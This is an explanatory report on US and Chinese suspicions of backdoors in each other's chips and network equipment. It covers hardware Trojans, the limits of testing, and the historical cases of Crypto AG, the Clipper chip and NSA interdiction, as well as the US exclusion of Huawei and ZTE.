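# US and Chinese suspicion of backdoors in each other's chips and hardware

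## Why a buyer cannot check a chip for hidden functions

The United States and China each suspect that the other's electronic equipment contains functions hidden from buyers. American officials say that Chinese equipment, from telephone networks to port cranes, could spy on its users or let someone in China switch it off. Beijing makes the same complaint about American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia, the American designer of the processors most used for AI, over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China under US export limits. The CAC said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contain mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown (TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, 2025). Nvidia replied in a statement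 that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

Neither government can rule out hidden functions by taking the other country's equipment apart. An engineer might find one, but even a year-long search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that none exists, because it covers a tiny part of what a modern processor can do.

### How a data-centre chip reaches its user

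Nvidia designs chips but relies on outside suppliers, most of them in Asia, for every phase of manufacturing, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Many suppliers have therefore handled a machine or its parts before the buyer receives it.

A chip can be compromised as early as the design stage, when engineers describe the circuit in code, buy some ready-made blocks from other firms, and use specialised software to turn the whole into a layout of transistors and wires. A dishonest employee, a block vendor or a tampered design tool could add a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, rates the designer as the most dangerous party. A good Trojan activates only on a very rare combination of inputs, and the designer knows which combinations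 are rare. On the paper's ten-point severity scale, a conspiracy of designer, integrator (who fits the blocks together) and manufacturer scores 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer 6. These scores are judgments rather than measurements, but their order makes sense.

The layout then goes to a foundry, which for Nvidia is TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. Someone who intercepts the file, or a foundry employee with access to it, could change the circuit before production. A supplier then packages the processor together with memory from SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung, and the packaged chip is tested. Rekhi and colleagues hold that nobody can insert a Trojan into the silicon once the chip is in its package. However, a corrupt test house could still approve a compromised chip, and whoever loads the chip's secret keys could copy them.

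Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble the products, and computer makers build them into servers alongside other companies' parts. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that this supply chain was "very complicated", according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. He was explaining how smugglers get the chips, but the same complexity helps anyone who wants to tamper with them. Circuit boards and firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a chip) can also carry Trojans, so a server can be compromised even if its processor is not.

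Someone can intercept equipment during shipping and alter it before the buyer receives it, a practice called interdiction. This could happen even at a stop the buyer knows about. When the US government licensed small sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, it required every unit to go through an inspection in the United States first. A Chinese customer has to trust that the inspectors did not alter the chips.

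The last step continues for as long as the machine runs, because its maker keeps issuing firmware updates. One update can change the behaviour of thousands of chips that nobody has physically touched since delivery.

### Four meanings of "backdoor"

Officials on both sides use one word for things that call for quite different evidence.

A backdoor, in the strict sense, is a way into a device that its maker or a third party has added without telling the owner, such as a master password that a router company builds in and leaves out of the manual. A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable the device remotely. It is a kind of backdoor if it is hidden and a kind of remote-management function if it is disclosed.

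An accidental vulnerability can give an outsider the same access as a deliberate backdoor. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips* mentions an already patched chain of flaws in Triton Inference Server, Nvidia's software for running AI models, that could have given remote attackers full control. Whether a flaw was deliberate hardly matters to the victim, but a diplomatic accusation depends on intent, which is seldom clear from the code. A state that plants a backdoor has good reason to disguise it as a bug, and a company whose bug was accidental cannot easily prove it.

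Makers also disclose some remote-management functions. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, gives "find my phone" and remote wipe as examples, and says they differ from backdoors because the user knows about them and controls them. But a user can know about a function without controlling it. By December 2026 Nvidia had said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The operators of those data centres know about the tool but cannot refuse it. Similarly, the US government openly announced that the Clipper chip, an encryption device it promoted in the 1990s, had a built-in way for officials to read the traffic. Reber still cites the chip as a warning against backdoors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant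 over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Laboratory tests on a chip cannot show whether a government has the legal power to make the manufacturer change it. Nvidia warns in its annual report that US export licences can impose conditions on the installation, maintenance and use of its products. China also has powers over foreign suppliers. The CAC cited three laws on data and network security when it summoned Nvidia and asked for documents. Neither example is an order to plant something in a customer's chip. But a buyer who thinks such an order is possible will worry even about a chip with no hidden functions, because the manufacturer could later be forced to change it.

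In its statement on the H20, the CAC conflated several of these, though each could be true while the others were false. It first cited American lawmakers' calls for trackable chips, which in July 2025 were only a proposed legal requirement. It then cited a technical capability that it said experts had revealed, and finally raised backdoor risks.

### Firmware signing, telemetry and remote attestation

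Much of the argument turns on three ordinary mechanisms, none of which was invented for spying.

Firmware signing controls what software a chip will accept. The maker signs each version of the firmware with a secret key, and the chip, which holds a matching public key, rejects anything whose signature fails the check. This stops a thief or a hostile technician from loading altered firmware, but it usually also stops the owner from replacing the maker's firmware with a version he trusts more. A valid signature shows only that the firmware was signed with the maker's key, so the chip will accept a harmful update if the maker signed it, whether freely or under orders, or if somebody else signed it with a stolen key.

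Telemetry is the operating data that a device reports, such as temperature, load or identity. Operators need it to keep large machines from overheating and to spot parts that are about to fail. Sharma (2026), in the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, says that telemetry can kill a chip remotely, but then clarifies that other firmware or management software has to act on the data to shut anything down. A chip that reports its condition therefore does not necessarily obey outside commands, though its reports can reveal a good deal about who is using it and how heavily.

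In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and a computer elsewhere checks the statement. The chip signs with a key unique to it, and the checker compares a fingerprint of the software with a list of approved versions. A company that rents a server can use this to confirm that the machine runs what the provider promised. However, the chip's maker normally vouches for the keys and the list, so a buyer who distrusts the maker learns little from the check. Nvidia has built a location check that relies partly on functions of this kind and estimates where a chip is from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

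### The limits of testing

The simplest test is to feed the chip inputs and check its outputs. But a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38. Testing a billion of them every second would take about 10^22 years, and an adder is one of the simplest parts of a processor. If an attacker had made one particular pair of numbers trigger a Trojan, a year of random testing at that speed would have about one chance in 10^22 of finding it. A whole chip is even harder to test because it has memory, so its response to an input can depend on everything that came before.

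Instead of testing every input, engineers can prove mathematically that a circuit matches its specification for all of them. But *TrojanZero* (2018), a paper about Trojans that evade detection, notes that the techniques with complete coverage work only on smaller circuits. They also require the design files, which the buyer of a commercial chip does not get.

Inspecting the silicon is hard even in a well-equipped laboratory, as Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Methods that leave the chip intact either need X-rays from a particle accelerator or produce images that are too coarse. The realistic method is to grind and etch the chip away and photograph it under an electron microscope, which destroys the chip and takes many hours on expensive equipment. Buyers can therefore inspect only a sample, and an attacker may have altered only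 part of the batch, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out.

Testing a sample of chips can miss a Trojan that is present in only some of them. Suppose that 100 chips in a delivery of 10,000 carry a Trojan. If the buyer picks 50 at random and destroys them to examine them, there is about a 60% chance that all 50 are clean. To reduce that chance to 5%, the buyer would have to destroy roughly 300, even if the laboratory never overlooked a Trojan in a chip it examined.

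Dorschel and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption. Chip designers build circuits from a library of small standard cells that each do one simple logical job. The researchers used microscope images of four chips, with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres, that Puschner and colleagues had published in 2023. They compared cells of the same width that do different jobs. Most pairs were easy to tell apart, but five pairs in the 28-nanometre library had identical patterns of connections, as did one pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. The closest pair in the 65-nanometre library scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of the look-alike pairs did opposite jobs, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that flips it.

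They then designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small processor core. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre one, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges always grant access, so any program could read protected secrets. The swaps did not require moving any wires. This weakens the NIST paper's argument that a manufacturer has to add hardware and so is easier to catch.

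The altered core was a design exercise that nobody fabricated. A tester would also detect the Trojan as soon as they ran a program that tried something forbidden. Better imaging might distinguish some of the pairs of look-alike cells, and designers can avoid using those cells. All four chips use much older technology than a current AI processor, but they are also easier to inspect than an AI processor with billions of transistors.

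Even with better microscopes, a buyer could not rule out a hidden function that was part of the original design. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design can be trusted and ask whether the factory followed it. That is the right question for Nvidia to ask about a foundry, but Beijing suspects Nvidia and Washington suspects Chinese manufacturers, so in both cases the suspect designed the product. If a chip matches its design down to the last transistor, the buyer learns only that the factory copied the design correctly. To find a hidden function in the design, the buyer would have to obtain the plans and work out what every part is for, including the many legitimate circuits for testing and repair.

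A buyer's findings apply only until the next firmware update. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that altered firmware can keep the same outward behaviour while changing who has privileges or how later updates are installed, on pathways that routine screening rarely exercises. A buyer can stay on the version that passed, but this leaves all its vulnerabilities in place, including those the maker later fixes. Disconnecting the machines from outside networks is the better precaution because it blocks remote commands and outgoing reports, but it does not stop a trigger hidden in the data the chip processes.

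### Grades of evidence

If nobody can prove that a chip is clean, "has China (or Nvidia) ruled it out?" is a poor question to put to an accusation. It is more useful to ask what the accuser has actually produced. The answers fall into four grades, strongest first:

1. Documented operation: official records, court evidence or the admissions of people who took part show that a state used the equipment to spy on its users or disable it.
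2. Component found: someone has opened a device and identified a part or a piece of code that the documentation leaves out. Who put it there, and whether anyone ever used it, may remain unknown.
3. Capability shown: a demonstration or the maker's own documents establish that the product can do the thing in question. Nvidia's location check belongs here, because Nvidia has demonstrated it to others in private. As described it is optional software that the customer installs, so it is no evidence of covert tracking.
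4. Allegation only: somebody with a stake in the matter says so. The CAC's charge against the H20 sits here. The passages quoted by TRT World and by the security writer Bruce Schneier, in Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, credit the discovery to American AI experts without giving a name or a test result.

A customer has no way to confirm Reber's statement that Nvidia's chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and Reber is an interested party. Sharma writes that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel publicly acknowledging that it remotely disabled chips in the field over an export-control violation. This is some evidence that no such disabling has occurred, but perhaps not much, because a chipmaker would gain little by announcing it.

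## How American agencies used exported equipment for spying (1970 to 2020)

The best-documented case of spying through exported equipment is that of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. From 1970, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company. Both agencies later compiled internal histories of the operation. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation, drew on both histories, and American and German officials did not dispute their authenticity. The case therefore meets the strongest of the four grades of evidence, documented operation.

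### The purchase of Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, Crypto's founder, made his fortune from a field cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he reached an unwritten understanding with William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and an old friend, that Crypto would sell its best machines only to countries Washington approved and weaker ones to everyone else. The CIA turned this into a paid licensing agreement in 1960. At that stage the Americans had not yet tampered with the machines.

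By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80, and the CIA worried about who would own the company next. French and German intelligence wanted to buy it together, and the Americans joined on condition that the French stayed out. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a technical history, the BND took over the shares on 4 June 1970 and passed half to the CIA eight days later. Crypto Museum gives the price as 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million, while the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's article, gives about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm helped hide the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved.

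Germany's intelligence service, the BND, came to fear exposure and agreed in 1993 to sell its half of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, to the CIA for about $17 million. The CIA ran the company alone until 2018, when it sold off the assets.

### How weakened algorithms made messages readable

An electronic cipher machine of this period used a secret key to generate a long stream of ones and zeros, which it combined with the message bit by bit. A recipient with the same machine and key could generate the same stream and remove it. Anyone else had to work out the stream, so the system's security depended on how hard that was.

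Crypto's electronic machines used shift registers to generate the stream of bits that disguised a message. A shift register is a row of bits that moves along one place at each step. The bit at the end joins the stream, and the machine fills the gap at the other end by adding bits from chosen positions. A simple register with 16 positions can go through at most 65,535 states before it starts again, and a poor choice of positions makes it repeat much sooner. When the stream repeats, the machine disguises two stretches of text with the same bits. A codebreaker can then combine the two disguised stretches so that the stream cancels out, leaving a mixture of the two texts to untangle. Real machines combined registers in more complicated ways, but the designer still decided how soon and how predictably the output repeated.

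In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks, an analyst at the American National Security Agency (NSA), realised that a designer could make the stream look random to a customer but repeat often enough for the NSA to break it. The NSA then designed the inner workings of the H-460, Crypto's first all-electronic model.

The rigged machines encrypted messages well enough to keep out most eavesdroppers. The NSA still had to intercept the messages and needed powerful computers to read them, but the weakness could cut months of work to seconds. Miller writes that the agency installed no crude "back doors", but the weakness was still a backdoor by the definition used here. No firewall could have stopped it, because the customer broadcast the weakly encrypted messages and the machine never had to contact the NSA.

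Crypto made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. In the 1960s the NSA and CIA also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would have different ideas of how to operate a machine securely. A buyer who checked his machine against its manual would therefore have been relying on a text those agencies had edited.

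According to the BND history quoted in the Daily Herald reprint, the partners wanted rigged algorithms to pass the usual statistical tests and, if anyone found the flaw, to be "easily masked as implementation or human errors". So they intended these backdoors to be hard to distinguish from accidental vulnerabilities.

Crypto Museum reports that by the end of the 1970s the NSA could read 96% of the traffic it intercepted from the electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced, compared with 7% from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor. These figures come from people with an interest in calling the operation a success, and outsiders cannot check them. But even half that gap would have been worth far more than $7 million.

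### Who bought the machines

Crypto sold machines to more than 120 countries according to Miller, and to over sixty according to *Operation Rubicon*, an account by the University of Warwick researchers Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring. In 1981 Saudi Arabia was the biggest customer, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea. India, Pakistan and the Vatican also bought the machines. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned* (2020) reports that several South American military governments in Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents, bought them too.

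NATO members were at first entitled to secure machines from Crypto, but the NSA kept removing countries from the list, over German objections. By the late 1980s, its targets among Crypto's customers included Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Turkey.

The NSA read Egyptian messages during the Camp David peace talks of 1978. During the Tehran hostage crisis, which began in 1979, its director could answer roughly 85% of President Carter's questions about Iranian reactions, because Iran and Algeria, the go-between, both used Crypto machines. Accounts of the Falklands War of 1982 conflict. According to the CIA history, the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's Crypto traffic. Crypto Museum maintains that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy showed the British how to break the ciphers.

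Miller writes that neither China nor the Soviet Union ever bought from Crypto, because both suspected its ties to the West. China is also absent from Crypto Museum's list of the customers that the NSA was targeting in the late 1980s. American codebreakers still learned a lot about both countries by reading the messages of governments that dealt with them, but the governments that refused to buy from a Western supplier fared better than those that bought.

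### Customers who noticed

Several customers found weaknesses on their own. The Italians and Egyptians had spotted one in the H-460 by 1976, and the Argentine navy found another in the newer HC-500 series in 1979. All of them took the problem to Crypto, which supplied a repair. The repaired machines were harder to break, but the NSA could still read their messages with more computing power. For one portable model, the repair was three memory chips that an engineer soldered onto the circuit board. A firmware update now does the same job, but a suspicious customer still depends on the company he suspects to supply it.

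Crypto's engineers were hard to manage because most of them did not know who owned the company and kept trying to make its machines secure. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, repaired equipment for Syria, and when the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic, the chief executive dismissed him. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation and had left by his own choice. Mengia Caflisch, hired in 1978, designed an algorithm so strong that the company had to stop production after 50 machines, which it sold to banks. Her colleague Jürg Spörndli worked out that he could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. The agencies eventually recruited a Swedish mathematics professor, Kjell-Ove Widman, whose reputation silenced most objections. After the Falklands War, he also persuaded the Argentines that the NSA had probably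 broken only an old voice scrambler and that their main machines were safe.

In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing of the operation. The BND secretly paid $1 million for his release, and he came home and told the press that the machines were rigged. Swiss federal police examined machines and found no evidence of rigging, according to Crypto Museum, and they closed their inquiry without establishing who owned the company. Michael Grupe, the chief executive, went on Swiss television to deny charges he knew were true. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately.

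### The disclosures of 2020 and the Swiss inquiry

The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published the story in February 2020. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, commented that people in the field had long known about the rigging and that only the classified documents were new. The Baltimore Sun had indeed reported the rigging in 1995. The company could still dismiss the reports then as the inventions of disgruntled former employees, but the agencies' own histories made that impossible.

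The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, opened an inquiry two days after the Post's article. In its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, although it found errors in the passages about Switzerland. It also found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The Swiss service let this continue and collected technical details so that it could read the messages too, and later did so with American consent. The service kept this from the ministers in charge of it until 2019. The GPDel judged the cooperation lawful but held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto did.

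*Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the reply from the Bundesrat (the Swiss government), rejected much of the criticism of the government's conduct and reported that other states had hardly reacted. Federal prosecutors had seized almost 400 devices from Crypto's successor companies. They closed the case because, in their view, the cooperation had had a sufficient legal basis since 2002, but they assumed that the exported machines had contained weaknesses that intelligence services could exploit if they knew about them.

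The committee believed that Crypto had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because the authorities could inspect the equipment and even influence its design. It thought a government could do this only with suppliers that develop and manufacture within the country, so it called buying encryption from foreign suppliers irresponsible. Chinese and American officials make much the same argument when they exclude each other's products.

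### The Clipper chip

While the CIA was buying out its German partner, the American government openly sought access to encrypted calls. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the NSA had designed. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt the call.

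To let investigators decrypt calls, each chip sent a short block of data at the start of a call. The block contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key, and a checksum, a number that let the receiving chip confirm that the block was genuine. The receiving chip would not work without a valid block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the 16-bit checksum was too short. A random block had one chance in 65,536 of passing, so a computer could keep trying blocks until one did. The user would then have the chip's strong encryption, but investigators could not get the key from the false block. Finding a false block took too long to be convenient for an ordinary phone call, and a longer checksum would have made it much harder.

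Clipper failed mostly for other reasons. Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed it, the NSA kept the encryption algorithm secret so outside experts could not freely examine it, and anyone who wanted privacy could use encryption software without escrow. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. Few people bought the devices, and the government gave up the plan within a few years.

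The Clipper chip is weak evidence of covert American tampering, because the government announced the access function and described its purpose. It does show that the government was willing to ask for such a function in commercial hardware, and that buyers with an alternative did not want it even when the terms were public.

### Intercepted routers and Huawei's servers

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013. Glenn Greenwald, one of those journalists, published several on the interdiction of shipments in his 2014 book *No Place to Hide*. In a 2010 internal newsletter, an NSA manager described how staff diverted servers and routers being shipped to surveillance targets, added hidden surveillance tools, repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, the American maker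 of network equipment.

This method did not require the manufacturer's cooperation or even its knowledge. Cisco said it did not help any government weaken its products, and its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama asking for rules to restrain such surveillance. The company later began sending some sensitive orders to addresses unconnected with the real customer, to make it harder for anyone watching the parcels to pick out a target. This is less effective against an agency that can read the order itself than against one that selects parcels by the name on the label.

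Interdiction is also a documented operation, because the NSA described it in its own documents. According to these documents, the agency chose shipments going to particular targets, which is much narrower than altering every router that Cisco exported.

A third set of documents concerns Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker that American officials had long called a security risk. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, in an operation called Shotgiant. The NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military, and to learn enough about its products to spy on the foreign customers who used them. The published documents did not settle whether those links existed. Avoiding American equipment does not necessarily protect a country from American surveillance, because the NSA can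 look for vulnerabilities in whatever the country buys instead.

### How Chinese officials use these cases

For years Beijing cited this history mainly in reply to the charges against Huawei. Foreign Ministry spokespeople added Crypto AG to the list after the 2020 disclosures. In September of that year China proposed a Global Data Security Initiative, under which technology suppliers would promise not to install backdoors in their products to take users' data or control their systems. In September 2023 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, wrote on WeChat that the NSA had begun breaking into Huawei's headquarters servers in 2009 and had kept monitoring them. This account broadly matches the Shotgiant documents.

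In July 2025 the same ministry warned more generally that foreign-made chips, devices and software might contain backdoors planted during design or manufacture. The CAC summoned Nvidia at the end of that month, but the CAC's short statement did not mention Crypto AG or the intercepted routers.

The older cases would have strengthened the CAC's argument, at least about motive. American agencies have spied through a manufacturer they owned and through equipment they intercepted on its way to the buyer, so a Chinese official has reason to suspect they might do it again. The Crypto affair is also a reason to put less trust in company denials and inspections. Grupe's denial was false, and a police examination of the machines found nothing.

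These cases are not evidence that anyone has altered an H20 or any other chip on sale today. Crypto was a small company with secret owners, and only a few executives knew the truth, yet its engineers kept finding the flaws. Such a secret would probably be harder to keep at Nvidia, a listed company with far more engineers, though a Trojan known to only a few people is possible. Crypto's method also would not transfer directly, because its customers broadcast the weakly encrypted messages themselves, whereas an AI chip in an isolated data centre would need some way to send information out. Interdiction seems easier to apply to AI chips because it needs no help from Nvidia, but it would put at risk only the shipments an agency chose to open, not the whole product line.

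## How the United States shut out Huawei and ZTE (2012 to 2026)

Between 2012 and 2026 the United States gradually closed its market to Huawei and ZTE, China's two main makers of telephone network equipment. American officials argued that the Chinese government could make the companies help it spy, and that this was reason enough to stop buying from them. The officials never published proof that either company had built a backdoor into its products.

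### The 2012 House report

In February 2011 Huawei published an open letter denying any security problem with its equipment and asking the American government to investigate the company, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (2012). The committee took up the request and also investigated ZTE. Its investigators interviewed officials at both companies' headquarters, and in September 2012 the companies sent witnesses to an open hearing. According to a committee press release, this was the first time Chinese executives had testified before Congress.

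The investigators wanted to know who owned the companies, who financed them and what the Communist Party committees inside them did. They found many of the answers vague or incomplete. They did not take the equipment apart, and the committee admitted that it lacked the expertise to check particular products for backdoors. Rogers and Ruppersberger, the committee's chairman and senior Democrat, concluded that China had the means, opportunity and motive to misuse telecommunications companies. They put some of their evidence in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence is.

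The committee urged American companies to avoid both suppliers. *US panel* (Pennington, 2012) reported that the committee also wanted regulators to block takeovers of American firms by Huawei and ZTE, and wanted government computer systems to exclude their components. The recommendations were not binding. The largest carriers mostly avoided Huawei, but small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap.

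ZTE objected that the committee had examined where suppliers were based rather than how secure their equipment was. In a statement carried by Converge Digest, it pointed out that the committee had left out Western suppliers and their Chinese manufacturing partners, which had provided most of the equipment in American networks. The objection has some force, because anyone able to tamper with products in a Chinese factory could do so whether the brand was Chinese or American.

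### From federal purchases to a ban on new products

Congress acted on the suspicion in August 2018 with Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. The Department of Defense lists the companies covered as Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Since 13 August 2019 the section has barred federal agencies from buying anything that uses these companies' equipment as a substantial or essential component, according to *Section 889 Policies*, a federal procurement page. A year later, a second part took effect that bars agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment themselves. Recipients of federal grants have had to follow similar limits since August 2020, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *What is Section 889 of the FY 2019 NDAA?* (2022).

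In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put Huawei on its Entity List, citing criminal charges that the company had evaded sanctions on Iran. Unlike Section 889, the listing restricted sales to Huawei, and American companies needed a licence to supply it. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, which stopped TSMC from producing Huawei's own processors. President Trump also signed an executive order in May 2019 that let the Commerce Secretary block purchases of communications technology that posed undue risks, according to the National Law Review.

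The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and radio networks, targeted sales to private customers. In 2020 it barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In March 2021 it published the Covered List of equipment and services that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. The list began with the five companies from Section 889, and the FCC added the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and the American arm of China Mobile a year later, according to Mondaq.

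At first, companies could still sell products on the Covered List. In November 2022, the FCC stopped authorising new Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment. Almost any device that emits radio energy needs this authorisation before anyone can import or sell it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the FCC had never before refused to authorise equipment on national-security grounds. The ban also covered equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua if it was intended for purposes such as public safety or guarding government buildings. Models that already had authorisation could stay on sale, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2022).

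### ZTE's sanctions case

ZTE nearly collapsed in 2018 over a separate dispute about sanctions. In March 2017 it had admitted to shipping American technology to Iran in breach of sanctions, and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS then found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, some of whom had received their full bonuses. In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. Because ZTE relied on American chips, it suspended its main operations within weeks. The Trump administration lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid another $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted outside compliance monitors.

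Nobody in this case accused ZTE of spying through its products. The company's false statements are a reason to trust its other assurances less, but they are not evidence of a backdoor. The episode also showed Chinese officials the danger of depending on the United States, since Washington had brought a large Chinese manufacturer to a halt without tampering with its devices.

### The argument from control of the maker

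American officials based their case on the Chinese state's power over Chinese companies. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017, says that all organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and must keep secret what they learn of it. A supplier of network equipment would be unusually useful to an intelligence service because it knows the design in detail, its technicians have access to customers' systems, and it keeps issuing firmware updates. Those updates can change the equipment after it has been inspected, so a clean inspection gives little assurance.

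Officials also pointed to ties between the firms and the state. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had been an engineer in the Chinese army. State-owned companies hold stakes in ZTE's largest shareholder. Huawei describes itself as owned by its employees, but in 2019 the American academics Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued that the employees hold only a contractual right to a share of the profits. The shares themselves belong to a trade union committee, and Chinese unions answer to the state's official federation. Huawei disputed this account of who controls it.

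Huawei responded to concerns about Chinese law in a legal opinion it submitted to the FCC in 2018. Its Chinese lawyers concluded that no Chinese law lets the government order a manufacturer to plant backdoors, and that the duty to assist applies only "in accordance with the law". Ren said in 2019 that he would refuse such a request. Huawei also argued that it had a strong motive not to spy, because one proven case would ruin its business abroad.

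The legal opinion seems the weakest of these replies. Whether a company could refuse the security services and survive matters more to a foreign buyer than the wording of the law, and China has no independent court where Huawei could expect to win that argument. The commercial motive is real, but it would protect customers only if Huawei's managers had a choice and thought they would be caught. Crypto AG had the same motive and still sold rigged machines for decades.

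But Beijing can use the American argument too. American law allows the government to demand companies' help with foreign intelligence and to forbid them to talk about it. If a legal power to compel the maker is enough to exclude its equipment, China needs no proof of wrongdoing to exclude Nvidia's. The argument also does not depend much on the 2017 law, since the House committee reached its conclusion five years before that law existed.

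The United States has therefore excluded suppliers as a precaution. Excluding an honest supplier raises prices and slows construction, but trusting a dishonest one could lead to the loss of telephone networks during a war, and a government that waited for proof might get it only then. This is a reasonable way to choose a supplier for a sensitive network. However, the bans are not evidence of whether Huawei has spied on anyone, and politicians who present them as evidence of guilt are wrong.

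### What the courts decided

Huawei sued over Section 889 in Texas in 2019. It argued that Section 889 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the Constitution forbids. In February 2020 the judge dismissed the case, holding that Congress may decide what federal money buys and that losing government customers is not a punishment in the constitutional sense. In June 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's ban on subsidised purchases from Huawei. It found that the FCC could consider national security when deciding how carriers may spend the subsidies.

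Hikvision and Dahua did slightly better when they challenged the 2022 ban. In 2024 another appeals court left the ban standing but rejected the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", which determined how many of their cameras the ban covered. The court called the definition "unjustifiably broad", according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). The judges in all these cases ruled on the powers of Congress and the FCC, and did not have to decide whether anyone's equipment contained a backdoor.

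### The claim about lawful interception

In February 2020 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei had secretly kept access to the wiretapping function in its network equipment for more than a decade. Most countries require carriers to be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it, so network equipment includes a function that copies the target's calls and data to the police. The carrier is supposed to control this function, and the equipment maker is supposed to have no access to it without the carrier's consent. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, said there was evidence that Huawei could reach sensitive information in systems it sold and maintained.

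The officials had shared their intelligence with Britain and Germany, but they published none of it and would not say whether Huawei had ever used the access. Huawei denied the charge and said only carriers could operate the interception systems. Outsiders have no evidence to test, so the charge remains an allegation only, the lowest of the four grades of evidence, even though the officials alleged a capability.

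The allegation is technically plausible. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders altered the software of telephone switches at Vodafone's Greek subsidiary and used the switches' interception functions to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. Investigators recovered traces of the altered software. The switches came from Ericsson, a Swedish company nobody suspected of involvement. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several large American carriers in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered taps, and they did not get in through Huawei equipment. Interception functions are a weak point in any manufacturer's equipment, and excluding Huawei removes only one route to them.

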